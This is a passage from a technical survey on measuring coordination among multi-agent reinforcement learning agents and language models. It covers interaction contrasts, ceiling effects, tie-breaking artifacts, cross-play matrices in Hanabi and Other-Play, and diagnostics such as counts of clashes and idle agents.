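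Psychologists make a related distinction between interactions that cross over and those that do not. In a crossover interaction, the better choice changes with the other factor, as when pulling A helps with one partner and hurts with another. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* warns that rescaling can remove or create a non-crossover interaction, and advises caution with scores such as the proportion of items a person recalls. According to *Annual Research Review*, a survey of work on childhood developmental disorders, even the direction of an interaction can change with the scale, except when a factor raises the risk in one group and lowers it in another.

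The scale should fit the question. The same review describes the additive scale as the accepted one for public health, where the number of cases matters, and recommends a multiplicative scale for studying a mechanism that works in stages. An operator deciding whether to buy a second hunting robot cares about extra catches, and the plain contrast correctly shows that the second robot adds less than the first. A researcher who wants to know whether the robots coordinate needs a scale on which the contrast is zero when the robots ignore each other. That scale depends on the task. It is the plain return if the jobs are separate, the logarithm of the failure probability if any one success is enough, and the logarithm of the success probability if every part has to work.

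### Scores with a ceiling

Many benchmarks have a maximum score $M$, so the contrast cannot exceed $M-J(a,r)-J(r,b)+J(r,r)$. Suppose the maximum is 1, each trained agent scores 0.8 with a random partner, and two random agents score 0.3. Even a perfect team then has a contrast of $1-0.8-0.8+0.3=-0.3$. A negative value on such a benchmark could come from interference, duplicated effort or a perfect team. Reporting the largest possible contrast beside the measured one would at least help readers identify the last case.

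Completion times have the same problem at the other end, because no task can take less than zero steps. Suppose a trained hunter catches prey at a steady rate of 0.04 per step and a random one at 0.01, and the rates add when two hunt together. The average capture time is then 12.5 steps for two trained hunters, 20 for a mixed pair and 50 for two random hunters. Replacing one random hunter with a trained one saves 30 steps, so doubling that saving predicts $50-30-30=-10$ steps for the trained pair, which is impossible. With capture rates instead of times, the contrast is $0.08-0.05-0.05+0.02=0$.

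A hunting simulation shows the effect of a ceiling on real learned agents. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) trained one, two or three predators to chase a single prey inside a square. Every agent, including the prey, learned its own policy and treated the others as part of the environment. The predators could accelerate at 120%, 100% or 80% of the prey's rate. In some conditions all the predators were rewarded for a capture, and in others only the one that made it.

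To predict how well predators would do without helping each other, Tsutsui and colleagues used the success rate of a lone hunter, $H_1$:

$$H_n=1-(1-H_1)^n$$

This is another form of the logarithm-of-failure scale. If an empty place, which always fails, stands in for a missing predator, the contrast on that scale is zero exactly when two predators succeed at the rate $H_2$.

Predators at least as fast as the prey succeeded in about 99% of hunts when hunting alone. On the plain scale, with an empty place as the baseline, the largest possible contrast for a pair is therefore $1-0.99-0.99+0=-0.98$. Taking logarithms corrects this, but two independent hunters would fail only once in 10,000 hunts, and Tsutsui and colleagues tested each condition on 1,000, too few to show that a pair does better than that. They saw little benefit from cooperation in these conditions and limited the rest of the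 analysis to slow predators.

A lone slow predator rarely succeeded, so a team had plenty of room to do better. Success rose with the number of predators, and by much more than the formula predicts in every case except two predators with individual rewards. Pairs with shared rewards also divided the work, with one chasing the prey while the other waited or took a different route. Tsutsui and colleagues mapped where each agent spent its time. The two predators' maps correlated with the prey's at 0.65 and 0.01 under shared rewards, and at 0.83 and 0.78 under individual rewards.

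Predators can beat the formula without adjusting to each other, because a prey that flees one predator can run into another that has paid no attention to its partner. Three predators did about equally well with shared and individual rewards, and Tsutsui and colleagues suggest that the edges of the area and the other predators' chasing helped block the prey's escape. The division of routes is therefore important additional evidence that the pairs with shared rewards adjust to each other.

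The prey also learned separately in each condition, so a lone predator and a pair did not face identical prey. A further experiment partly addressed this by having ten people each control the prey with a joystick, for 50 hunts in every slow condition. The predators' success again rose with their number. The 10 random seeds in the simulation set different starting positions for the tests, so the small spread between them does not show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

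A team score below the formula's prediction is also hard to interpret, because some hunts are harder than others for every hunter. Suppose a hunter succeeds in 90% of easy hunts and 10% of hard ones, and half the hunts are hard. Its average success rate is 50%, so the formula predicts 75% for two such hunters. Two hunters who ignore each other would succeed in only 59% of hunts, because they tend to fail in the same ones. An evaluator can avoid this error by applying the formula separately to each starting position, then averaging the results.

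### Tasks that one agent can solve

Agents that can do a task alone often learn to do it alone, even when working together earns a higher reward. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* describes simulated robots that evolved to hunt hares or stags. Robots earned 50 for a hare however they caught it, 50 for a stag that one robot hunted alone, and 500 for a stag they hunted together. In 25 of 30 runs, robots that had started as hare hunters evolved to hunt both animals alone. Only two populations switched completely to stags.

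*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks that require cooperation from those that only allow it. Its example is Overcooked, a game in which two players put onions in a pot and serve soup. In one kitchen, neither player can finish a soup alone. In another, one player can do the whole job, but the two can save walking by passing onions across a counter.

Biswas and colleagues paired trained agents with people and with learned models of people. They counted how often one player's action made a later action by the other possible, such as putting down an onion that the partner then picked up. The onion had to end up in a finished soup, and passing it back and forth did not count. These handovers were consistently rare, and teams with higher rewards did not necessarily have more of them. A person can keep the team's reward high by compensating for an agent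 that never cooperates.

The contrast can still be hard to interpret when the task requires cooperation. If neither player can score alone and the baseline agent stands idle, then $J(a,r)$, $J(r,b)$ and $J(r,r)$ are all 0, and the contrast equals the team's whole return. Any team that serves a single soup then has a positive contrast, however badly its members work together, so a positive contrast shows only that the task needs two active players.

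### Independent and central learning in a predator–prey game

Atif, Hajji and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, looked for coordination in a task where one agent can succeed alone. Predators hunt prey on a small grid, and the agents have physical limits such as speed and stamina. The learners are *tabular*, meaning they store a separate value for each action in each state. Researchers can therefore inspect every value, and there are no neural network errors that could affect the result.

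The study compares two ways of learning. *Independent Q-learning* extends the method of Claus and Boutilier's simpler learners to tasks with many states. Each agent keeps its own table $Q_i(s,a_i)$, and now moves each value toward the reward $r_i$ plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$:

$$Q_i(s,a_i)\leftarrow Q_i(s,a_i)+\alpha\left[r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')-Q_i(s,a_i)\right]$$

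Here $\alpha$ is the size of the adjustment. In *central Q-learning*, a team of two keeps one table, $Q(s,a_1,a_2)$, of the value of each pair of actions in each state, and learns from the sum of its members' rewards. Each agent can move in four directions or stay put, so an independent learner stores 5 values for each state and a central learner stores 25.

Atif and colleagues compared the methods on two grids, with six settings of the agents' physical limits and 10 seeds. They fixed their predictions in advance and used seven measures. Their decision rule required a pair both to earn more than its members' separate skills would explain and to show visible teamwork.

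In 20 of 24 cases, trained predators caught prey together more often than random predators did. The pair did better in only 2 cases than its members' separate skill would explain, so at most two cases could meet both requirements.

Joint captures are weak evidence of coordination here, because two competent predators that each head for the nearest prey will often arrive together even if they ignore each other. But the rarity of pair gains is also weak evidence against coordination. One predator can catch prey without help, so a second partly duplicates its work, like the second hunter in the example above. Predators that coordinated slightly could therefore still show no gain as a pair. The results show only that, in most cases, the score gave no reason to credit the predators with more than separate skill.

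### Changing one side at a time

Atif and colleagues use "self-play" and "cross-play" in a different sense from elsewhere in this field. In their study, "self-play" means that predators and prey learned by the same method, and "cross-play" means that the two sides learned by different methods. Both terms describe opponents, regardless of whether teammates come from the same training run.

When the researchers compared games in which predators and prey used the same method, the ranking of the two methods reversed as the agents' speeds changed. It did not reverse when they compared the methods separately for each role. Switching from an all-independent game to an all-central game changes both the predators and the prey, so a longer hunt could mean worse predators, better prey or both.

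An earlier version of the study, with two predators and two prey on an 8×8 grid, gives a clear illustration. These are the average numbers of steps per episode over the last 10,000 of 40,000 training episodes:

| Speed setting | Independent predators, independent prey | Central predators, independent prey | Independent predators, central prey | Central predators, central prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
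| Equal speed | 24.9 | 54.4 | 113.2 | 48.6 |
| Predators faster | 17.5 | 30.1 | 71.4 | 40.2 |
| Prey faster | 22.4 | 61.5 | 96.4 | 42.2 |

In the same-method games, the independent learners had shorter hunts at all three speeds. The earlier version reported this advantage in all 10 seeds, with a *p*-value of 0.00195, the smallest its paired test can give with that many seeds. But the independent predators were quicker only against independent prey. Against central prey, the central predators were quicker at every speed. Despite the small *p*-value, the table therefore does not show that independent predators are better overall.

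Hunts were long when independent predators chased central prey. The earlier version described this as a breakdown in coordination, but prey that are harder to catch would also lengthen the hunts, so episode length alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Acting on the joint table

A central learner's table contains information about which actions go well together, but agents can lose this information when they use the table. To let each predator choose its own move, the earlier version averaged the stored values over all the partner's possible actions, treating them as equally likely:

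$$\bar Q(s,a_1)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{a_2}Q(s,a_1,a_2)$$

In the lever game, a perfect joint table contains 1 for A with A, 1 for B with B, and 0 for the two mismatches. But averaging the table over the partner's two actions gives 0.5 for both A and B, the same score each would get with a random partner.

Alternatively, both agents can find the best pair of actions in the table and each play its own half. This needs no communication if they see the same state, use the same table and settle ties the same way. In one setting of the predator–prey study, acting on the best joint action cut capture time by 42%. A poor result for central learning can therefore come from how the agents use the table after learning, even if the shared learning worked well. Agents that see different parts of the world could not always coordinate this way, because they might look up different states.

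### A tie-breaking rule that looked like teamwork

After averaging, both levers have a value of 0.5, so they are tied. If each agent breaks the tie at random, the pair scores 0.5 on average. If the program always takes the first action on its list, both agents pull A and get a perfect score of 1. The learned values are identical in the two cases, so the difference in score comes entirely from the program's tie-breaking rule.

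Atif and colleagues found this kind of effect in their own experiment. On the larger grid, the default rule for breaking ties decided which learning method won and made the predators' moves look coordinated. A shared default happens to be a useful convention in the lever game, but on a grid it could make two predators step in the same direction merely because neither has learned anything about its situation. A measure based on matching moves would count this as teamwork.

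Ties are common if the agents have little experience of each state. On the earlier version's 8×8 grid, the four agents can stand in more than ten million arrangements, ignoring stamina, but training lasted at most 8 million steps (40,000 episodes of 200 steps). Many states must have gone unvisited, and in those states every action still has its starting value. A central learner also has five times as many values to fill in for each state, so the default may affect the two methods differently.

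Repeating the training does not solve this problem, because every run uses the same default. Atif and colleagues warn that a comparison can produce a large, significant and repeatable difference that comes only from such a detail. An evaluator can easily test for this by breaking ties at random and checking whether the ranking changes. The evaluator can also apply the teamwork measures to untrained agents with the usual default, since any coordination they appear to show cannot come from learning.

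The scores compare the methods after a fixed amount of training, and their order could also change with longer training. In the earlier version, Atif and colleagues froze the independently trained predators and trained new prey against them for 20,000 episodes. They concluded that even their best-performing combination had not settled into play that neither side could improve on. They suggest longer runs and different starting values in the tables to resolve some of the open cases.

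Small grids and tabular learners make the tie-breaking effect easy to trace, but they don't show how often neural networks have similar problems. A network rarely gives two actions exactly equal values, so such ties should be less common, although other programming defaults could still matter. The most useful extension that Atif and colleagues propose is a task in which one predator cannot make a capture alone, so that duplicated effort no longer hides the benefits of working together. Any successful pair in such a task would score higher than its members would alone, so the comparison would have to be between trained pairs, such as pairs that learned together and pairs assembled from separate training runs.

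## Exchanging partners between training runs

Cross-play compares trained pairs with other trained pairs, so the evaluator does not have to choose a baseline agent. If agents do much worse with partners from other runs than with their own, they were probably relying on habits that only their training partners shared.

### The cross-play matrix

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, set out the usual calculation for a two-player game:

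1. Train the method $S$ times from different seeds. Run $i$ produces a first player $\pi_i^1$ and a second player $\pi_i^2$.
2. Pair the first player from every run with the second player from every run, and measure each pair's team return over many episodes.
3. Enter the results in an $S\times S$ table, the *cross-play matrix*, with $X_{ij}=J(\pi_i^1,\pi_j^2)$ in row $i$ and column $j$.
4. Average the diagonal, where both players come from the same run, to get the self-play score. Average all the other cells to get the cross-play score.

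$$\overline{SP}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_i X_{ii}\qquad\qquad \overline{XP}=\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}X_{ij}$$

The *gap* is $\overline{SP}-\overline{XP}$, the mean self-play score minus the mean cross-play score. Each pair of runs has two cells because the players may have different jobs. If one player gives hints and the other acts on them, the hinter from run 1 may work well with the actor from run 2 while the hinter from run 2 fails with the actor from run 1. For larger teams, Forkel and colleagues take each member from a different run and average over all the ways of assigning runs to positions in the team.

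Suppose four runs of the lever game produce two teams that always pull A and two that always pull B:

| First player from | Run 1 (A) | Run 2 (A) | Run 3 (B) | Run 4 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (A) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 2 (A) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 3 (B) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run 4 (B) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The self-play score is 1. Four of the 12 cells off the diagonal contain a 1, so the cross-play score is 0.33 and the gap is 0.67.

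Another four runs of the same method could give a different answer. If each run settles on A or B with equal probability, the cross-play score is 0.33 after a two–two split, 0.5 after a three–one split and 1 if all four runs agree. All four agree one time in eight, and the evaluator then sees no gap. With ten runs, this happens one time in 512. Real cross-play scores also tend to cluster around several values, so Wolski and colleagues recommend training enough seeds to capture all the clusters.

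The pattern in the matrix matters as well as the average. In the lever example, the 1s form two blocks, one for each convention. *ConventionPlay* (2026) uses this kind of pattern to find the conventions in a group of trained agents. It defines a system of conventions as a collection of sets that together cover all possible policies, and uses only their return to determine whether two policies are compatible. The sets can overlap, because an adaptable agent may follow one convention with some partners and another with others.

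### Reading the gap

Every agent has the same weight in the self-play average as in the cross-play average, so a gap between the two must come from how the agents work together, not from one average including better agents.

The gap is closely related to the interaction contrast. For two runs, it is exactly half the contrast, with the agents from one run as the trained pair and those from the other as the baseline:

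$$\overline{SP}-\overline{XP}=\tfrac12\left(X_{11}-X_{12}-X_{21}+X_{22}\right)$$

With more runs, the gap is the average of this quantity over all pairs of runs. Using trained agents as the baseline removes much of the extent to which skill confounds the comparison. If two hunters ignore each other and every run produces equally good hunters, every cell of the matrix has the same value and the gap is zero.

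The gap can again be misleading when one run produces more skilled agents than the other. If run 1 produces the skilled workers from the build-and-deliver example and run 2 the random ones, the two original teams succeed 20% of the time on average and the mixed teams 12%. The gap is 0.08, although no agent relies on a convention. An evaluator should therefore check that the diagonal scores are similar before attributing a gap to conventions.

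A small gap can mean that the agents play equally badly with every partner. While developing Other-Play, Hu and colleagues also trained Hanabi agents by *k-level reasoning*, in which each agent learns to play with a partner that reasons one level less deeply. The level-1 agents scored 1.04 out of 25 with themselves and 1.06 with agents from other runs. Forkel and colleagues found something similar in Yokai, a newer cooperative game that researchers have proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. Rewarding agents for random choices closed the gap only when the reward was so large that they could no longer learn effectively.

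A small gap can also mean that all the runs learned the same convention. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that, for simulated drivers trained from five seeds, cross-play closely matched self-play in success and in how realistic the driving was. This is good evidence that the drivers did not depend on one seed's habits, but the matrix would look the same if all five runs had learned the same unusual habit. In the lever game, agents that always break ties in favour of the first action on their list would also pass the test, but they would fail with another company's agents if that company listed the levers in the opposite order.

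### Hanabi and Other-Play

Cross-play became a standard test largely through work on Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Two to five players try to lay out cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, earning a point for each correctly played card, up to 25. On each turn, a player gives a hint about the colour or number of another player's cards, plays a card or discards one. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and a discard returns a token. The third wrong play ends the game.

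Hints are scarce, so good players give them extra meaning. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a player who tells a partner that a card is green. The partner learns that the card is green whatever the players have agreed. If they have agreed to name colours only for playable cards, the partner also learns that the card is safe to play. Agents that train together develop many such conventions, which vary unpredictably between runs. In the earlier Other-Play experiments, one agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run understood the same hint as "play your second card".

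*Other-Play* is a training method that discourages arbitrary choices. Hu and colleagues introduced it with a game in which two agents each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together usually settle on one of the nine and score 1. But an agent can't predict which of the nine a new partner will choose, and if both pick one of them at random, they match only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever is a better choice with a new partner because it is the only one that the rules distinguish from the others.

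In training, Other-Play randomly relabels the interchangeable options, separately for each agent. If $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, the method looks for the joint policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

Two agents that both favour "lever 3" now usually pull different levers, because one agent's lever 3 may be the other's lever 7. The 0.9 lever has no equivalent, so its label never changes. Agents trained this way learned to pull it and earned 0.9 both with their own partners and with agents from other runs. The two-lever game has no lever without an equivalent, so even Other-Play cannot raise the score between agents from different runs above 0.5.

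Hu and colleagues relabelled the card colours in Hanabi. They tested four training methods and trained 12 agents with each, using every combination of four network designs and three seeds. Every pairing of agents trained with the same method played 10,000 games. In two of the methods, the network also learned to predict which of the agent's own cards were safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
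|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores differ by at most 0.16 points, while the cross-play scores differ by almost 20. Agents trained with Other-Play could still develop some private conventions. One agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works the same way however the colours are swapped. Removing just the worst of the 12 Other-Play agents raises their average cross-play score from 15.32 to 18.28.

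Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two bots. The Other-Play bot, which also had card prediction, averaged 15.75 points with people, while a leading bot trained by ordinary self-play averaged 9.15. Each bot played the same 20 decks once, and the Other-Play bot scored higher on 15 of them.

The bots' cross-play scores were much closer together. The self-play bot averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed, and the group that included the Other-Play bot averaged 22.07. A high cross-play score therefore did not guarantee good play with people. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, call cross-play an easy-to-measure proxy for cooperation with people or with completely different AI agents.

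### Better scores from simpler training

*Off-belief learning* trains each agent to interpret its partner's past actions as if a fixed policy, such as random play, had chosen them, but to expect sensible play from then on. Since even a random hint is true, an agent told that a card is green learns its color but reads no further meaning into the hint. In theory, every run then learns the same policy. These agents scored 20.92 in Hanabi without relying on conventions. The process can be repeated in levels, each using the previous level's policy as the assumption about past play, so that agents develop conventions in the same order in every run. At the fourth level, agents scored 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play.

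Forkel and colleagues did even better with an ordinary learning algorithm. They raised the bonus for random choices from 0.01 to 0.05, or to 0.08 with five players. After training, each agent always took the action it considered most likely, so random actions no longer hurt performance.

| Players | Small bonus, self-play | Small bonus, cross-play | Large bonus, self-play | Large bonus, cross-play |
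|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

For two players, the larger bonus lowered the self-play score by 0.03 points and raised the cross-play score by 9. A second network design scored 24.46 in two-player cross-play and 23.59 with five players. The previous best two-player score was 24.30. Forkel and colleagues chose the bonus from earlier runs and then trained new ones for this comparison, so the result does not come from picking lucky seeds. However, each setting had only four or five seeds, all sharing a network design, whereas the 2020 comparison mixed four designs.

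A large bonus can lead agents to a worse choice. Suppose matching on lever A or B gives a reward of 3 and matching on lever C gives 2. Forkel and colleagues show that, with a large enough bonus, the agents favour A and B equally. They then choose between the two at random and average 1.5, although they could get 2 by always pulling C.

Language models score much lower in Hanabi. According to Hayler and colleagues, the strongest agents in another 2026 benchmark averaged about 15 points, even when software made logical deductions for them. Experienced human players usually score above 20.

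### Seeds and implementations

Two companies that adopt the same training algorithm would normally each write their own code, but researchers usually test cross-play by changing the seed in a single program. Wolski and colleagues tested whether changing the seed is a fair substitute for separately written code. They trained Yokai agents with Other-Play in 22 versions of the code, with eight seeds each, giving 176 policies. The versions differed in details such as the type of neural network, the starting weights, the number of layers and whether the learning rate fell during training.

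The researchers discarded 11 versions whose average self-play score was below 5. For the rest, they compared the average score in *within-implementation* cross-play, where partners come from different seeds of the same version, with the average in *cross-implementation* cross-play, where partners come from different versions.

| Partners | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same version, different seeds | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
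| Different versions | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

Changing the version lowered the score by only 0.04 points on average, so Wolski and colleagues conclude that different seeds are a reasonable stand-in for different implementations. The first interval is fairly wide, though. If the two averages were independent, a real difference of about 0.3 points would still be compatible with the results. Both averages are also below 5, the minimum average self-play score a version needed to stay in the study. Agents therefore did somewhat worse with new partners than in self-play, even when those partners came from their own version.

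Discarding the weak versions made the comparison easier to interpret, because a poor player lowers the score of every team it joins, whatever its conventions. It is also realistic up to a point, since a developer can see a low self-play score without an outside partner and would probably fix the program before using it. But half the versions failed this check, so the study does not show that Other-Play works however someone implements it. The result applies to pairs of developers who have each produced a competent team.

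The selection may also have removed some of the versions most likely to be incompatible across runs. All 11 remaining versions used *recurrent* networks, which can carry information from one step to the next. In Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues found that agents without this memory needed a much larger randomness bonus to be compatible with agents from other runs.

Wolski and colleagues made all the changes themselves, and each version used the same underlying learning algorithm. Independent teams might also interpret the method differently, for example by disagreeing about which options are interchangeable. The study covers one game and one coordination method, because training one seed took up to nine hours on a graphics processor. Its result may not hold for off-belief learning or other games.

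### Cat and Dog

Hayler and colleagues studied language models in nine small games, each designed to isolate one kind of coordination problem. One is *Cat & Dog*, the guessing game in which the first player can signal with a light or remove the wall. Its two signalling conventions, "light on means cat" and "light on means dog", are equally good but incompatible:

| First player | Second player reads "on" as cat | Second player reads "on" as dog |
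|---|---|---|
| Light on for cat | 10 | −10 |
| Light on for dog | −10 | 10 |
| Removes the wall | 5 | 5 |

If a fraction $m$ of possible partners share the first player's convention, signalling earns $20m-10$ on average. This is more than the 5 earned by removing the wall only if $m$ is above 0.75. Two strangers with no reason to prefer either convention match half the time and average 0 by signalling, so the first player should remove the wall. The prompts told the models that they would play with independently developed partners and asked them to aim for a high score with them.

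In one set of tests, five models each wrote six programs that specified how both players should act. The table gives the average scores:

| Model | One program plays both parts | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
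| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

The same-model scores are imprecise because each comes from only three pairs of programs. For example, two matching pairs and one clashing pair would produce Grok's 3.33. Even so, the results for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 show why a small gap between runs can mislead. Each model's separately written programs worked almost perfectly together but did worse than chance with other models' programs. Each model had its own convention, and repeated runs of that model alone would never have revealed this incompatibility.

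Many programs took their conventions from the words in the instructions. "Cat" comes before "dog" in the alphabet, but the models differed in how they ordered the light's two states. Some treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so they used "off" for the cat. In German the alphabetical order is reversed, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

Shared labels can also help agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners. In *Tiny Hanabi*, the first player's action signals which of two cards that player holds. The original game has only one best joint policy, worth 10. Hayler and colleagues also made a version with two equally good conventions worth 10 and a safe option worth 8. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 in this version and only 6.48 in the original, even though the new version ought to be harder for partners who haven't played together. In the altered game, the models chose the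 same convention by following alphabetical order, whereas in the original, alphabetical order suggested a worse policy that competed with the best one.

### Why a model can fail with itself

In a second set of tests, the models chose each action directly from a text description, without writing a program. A model can fail here even when it plays both parts, because it receives a separate prompt for each part and nothing ensures that it reads signals the same way it sends them. By contrast, reinforcement learning adjusts the two players in a pair to each other, and a program specifies both players at once.

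Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so the light carried no information. A second player that guesses is right half the time and scores 0 on average. Over 100 games paired with itself, Grok averaged −0.75 and failed 53% of the time. GPT-5.2 did better, averaging 4.50, partly because it removed the wall in about three-quarters of cases.

Randomness can cause the same failure. If a model picks lever A 70% of the time and lever B otherwise, two independent copies match with probability $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$.

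Hayler and colleagues also told the models that their partner was an identical copy. This made the results worse, although it should help a model that has a consistent idea of the natural signal. GPT-5.2 now removed the wall in only about 5% of cases and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. Among newer models at high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 74% of tests of the original game, Grok 4.5 in 49% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 11%.

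Programs can fail with copies of themselves for another reason. In one game, two players try to match on one of five levers over ten rounds, but each sees the levers numbered in a different random order. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged 2.27 matches when one program played both parts and 9.18 when two of its separately written programs played together, so this gap is negative. The copies probably score lower because they change levers at the same moments and keep failing to match, like the copying agents in the ten-round lever game.

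### Shared written principles

Developers who cannot agree on a convention for every possible game may still agree on general rules. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short set of principles and added it to every model's prompt. The principles tell the model to avoid any policy that depends on an arbitrary convention, such as a signal it could replace with an equivalent one or a division of roles it could reverse.

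In Cat & Dog, the principles raised the average score for pairs of programs written by different models from −0.51 to 4.46. The average for one program playing both parts fell from 9.75 to 5.50, because most programs now removed the wall. Models that acted directly from text benefited more. In a test with four models, every pairing scored 5 in all five of its games. Giving the models examples of good coordination in other games worked much less well than the principles.

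The principles reduced the failure rate of text-based Grok 4.1 Fast in six of the nine games and of GPT-5.2 in five. The programs improved mainly in Cat & Dog and one other game. Hayler and colleagues also had a language model search for better principles. It found a rule, about a third as long as the handwritten principles, for models to prefer actions that make sense under several possible interpretations. This rule helped text-based Grok more than the handwritten principles did, but neither improved scores in a small form of Hanabi.

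Avoiding arbitrary conventions is a disadvantage when players need one. In *Brittle Bridge*, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long, so one has to go first. With the principles, Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because each player waited for the other. Its average score still improved greatly, since waiting lowers the score much less than a collapse does.

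The drawback of the principles is clearest in a ten-round game similar to Cat & Dog, in which players have time to learn each other's signals. In self-play without the principles, Grok averaged 95.80 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.71. With them, both scored exactly 50, because they took the safe 5 points in every round and never formed a convention. Hayler and colleagues consider this caution preferable to depending on a signal that the partner may misread. It is sensible for strangers who meet once, but it gives up almost half the available reward when the same partners can learn from each round.

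## Measuring how the agents coordinate, beyond the score

Cross-play shows whether agents depend on particular partners, but like the other scores it uses only the team return. To find differences between teams with the same return, an evaluator has to record what the agents do during an episode. A *process diagnostic* measures how agents interact during a task. Some diagnostics count events, such as two robots blocking each other, and others measure whether the agents' actions are statistically related.

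### Counting clashes and lost turns

Cardei and colleagues group their diagnostics under four headings and choose different measures for each task. They use their own job-choosing simulation, Level-Based Foraging and a simulated warehouse:

| | Choosing jobs on a map | Foraging | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Jobs that several agents pick at once | Failed attempts to collect food | Blocked forward moves |
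| Joint completion | Jobs finished per step | Food items collected | Deliveries |
| Division of labour | Different jobs assigned at once | How evenly agents take part | How evenly robots share the deliveries |
| Efficiency | Turns lost to clashes | Delay before agents collect an item they could already collect | Steps per delivery |

In the job-choosing task, an *assignment conflict* is a job that more than one agent picks at the same moment. If $n_t(j)$ agents pick job $j$ at time $t$, the number of conflicts is the number of jobs with $n_t(j)>1$. *Forced idling* is the number of agents that lose their turn because a nearer agent picked the same job. If three of five agents pick one job and the other two pick another, there are two conflicts and three idle agents. If all five pick the same job, there is only one conflict but four idle agents.

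Cardei and colleagues trained agents with up to nine methods in nine settings, using five seeds for each. They compared every pair of methods within each setting, which gave 276 comparisons. In 121 of these, the average returns were within 1% of each other. Among those 121 pairs, 38 differed at least twofold in forced idling, including all 31 that differed at least twofold in conflicts. Nine pairs differed at least fivefold on one or both measures.

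One of the largest differences in conflicts and idle agents occurred with five agents and 100 jobs, even though the scores were close. Independent Q-learning earned 6,106 and MAA2C earned 6,090. Each time agents had to choose, independent Q-learning averaged 0.101 conflicts and 0.154 idle agents, while MAA2C averaged 0.016 and 0.017.

The returns are so close because clashes waste very little time in this task. At least one agent gets a job each time agents choose, so 100 jobs allow at most 100 rounds of choosing. The independent learners therefore lost at most about 15 turns per episode to clashes. At their average speed, an episode lasted about 490 steps, or nearly 2,500 turns across the five agents. The diagnostic shows a real difference in behaviour, but an operator would have little reason to care about it unless clashes did more harm in another task, for example because robots could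 damage each other.

The count of 38 pairs also calls for some caution. In the smallest setting, a central learner had 0.093 conflicts per choice and IPPO, a version of MAPPO in which each agent learns separately, had 0.040. This difference is more than twofold, but it was not significant in the paper's own test. The pairs also overlap. MAPPO and IPPO have identical average returns in seven of the nine settings, so comparing a third method with each of them counts the same comparison twice.

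Two diagnostics can also measure nearly the same thing. Each job is assigned once and finished once, so the number of different jobs assigned per step is almost the same as the number finished per step. In the published results, the measure of division of labour is close to the completion rate divided by the number of agents, so it adds little evidence about how the agents divided the work.

### Penalising clashes

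The job-choosing task has no direct penalty for clashes, which might explain why some methods have so many. Cardei and colleagues therefore retrained three methods with five agents and 12 jobs, subtracting 1 from the training reward for every agent that lost a clash. They did not include the penalty in the final return.

The conflict rate fell by 22.4% for FDQN, which controls all the agents centrally, by 11.7% for QMIX, which combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team, and by 3.8% for independent Q-learning. The return changed by less than 0.4% for all three. The 3.8% reduction may be noise, since the 95% confidence interval for independent Q-learning's conflict rate in the main results for this setting extended about 4% either side of the average.

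Even with the penalty, independent Q-learning had about three times the conflict rate of FDQN, so the missing penalty was not the only reason for the differences between methods.

In foraging, the diagnostics showed a more useful difference. With two agents that could see the whole grid, MAPPO had a return of 0.984 and independent Q-learning 0.994. But 53% of the MAPPO agents' attempts to collect food failed because the participating agents' levels were too low, compared with 19% for the independent learners. The independent learners also collected food 16% faster. The return did not show this difference in speed because it mostly reflects how much food a team collects.

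### When low interference means little work

In one warehouse with four robots, the robots trained with MAPPO had 0.16% of their forward moves blocked, while those trained with IPPO had 2.27% blocked. But the MAPPO team averaged 0.12 deliveries per episode of up to 500 steps, and the IPPO team averaged 2.71. Robots that rarely carry shelves to the delivery point have fewer chances to get in each other's way.

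Efficiency measures can also mislead when a team delivers nothing. In that case, the software recorded "steps per delivery" as 0, although a low value is normally good. Cardei and colleagues warn against reading this 0 as efficient work, and recommend interpreting every diagnostic together with the amount of work completed.

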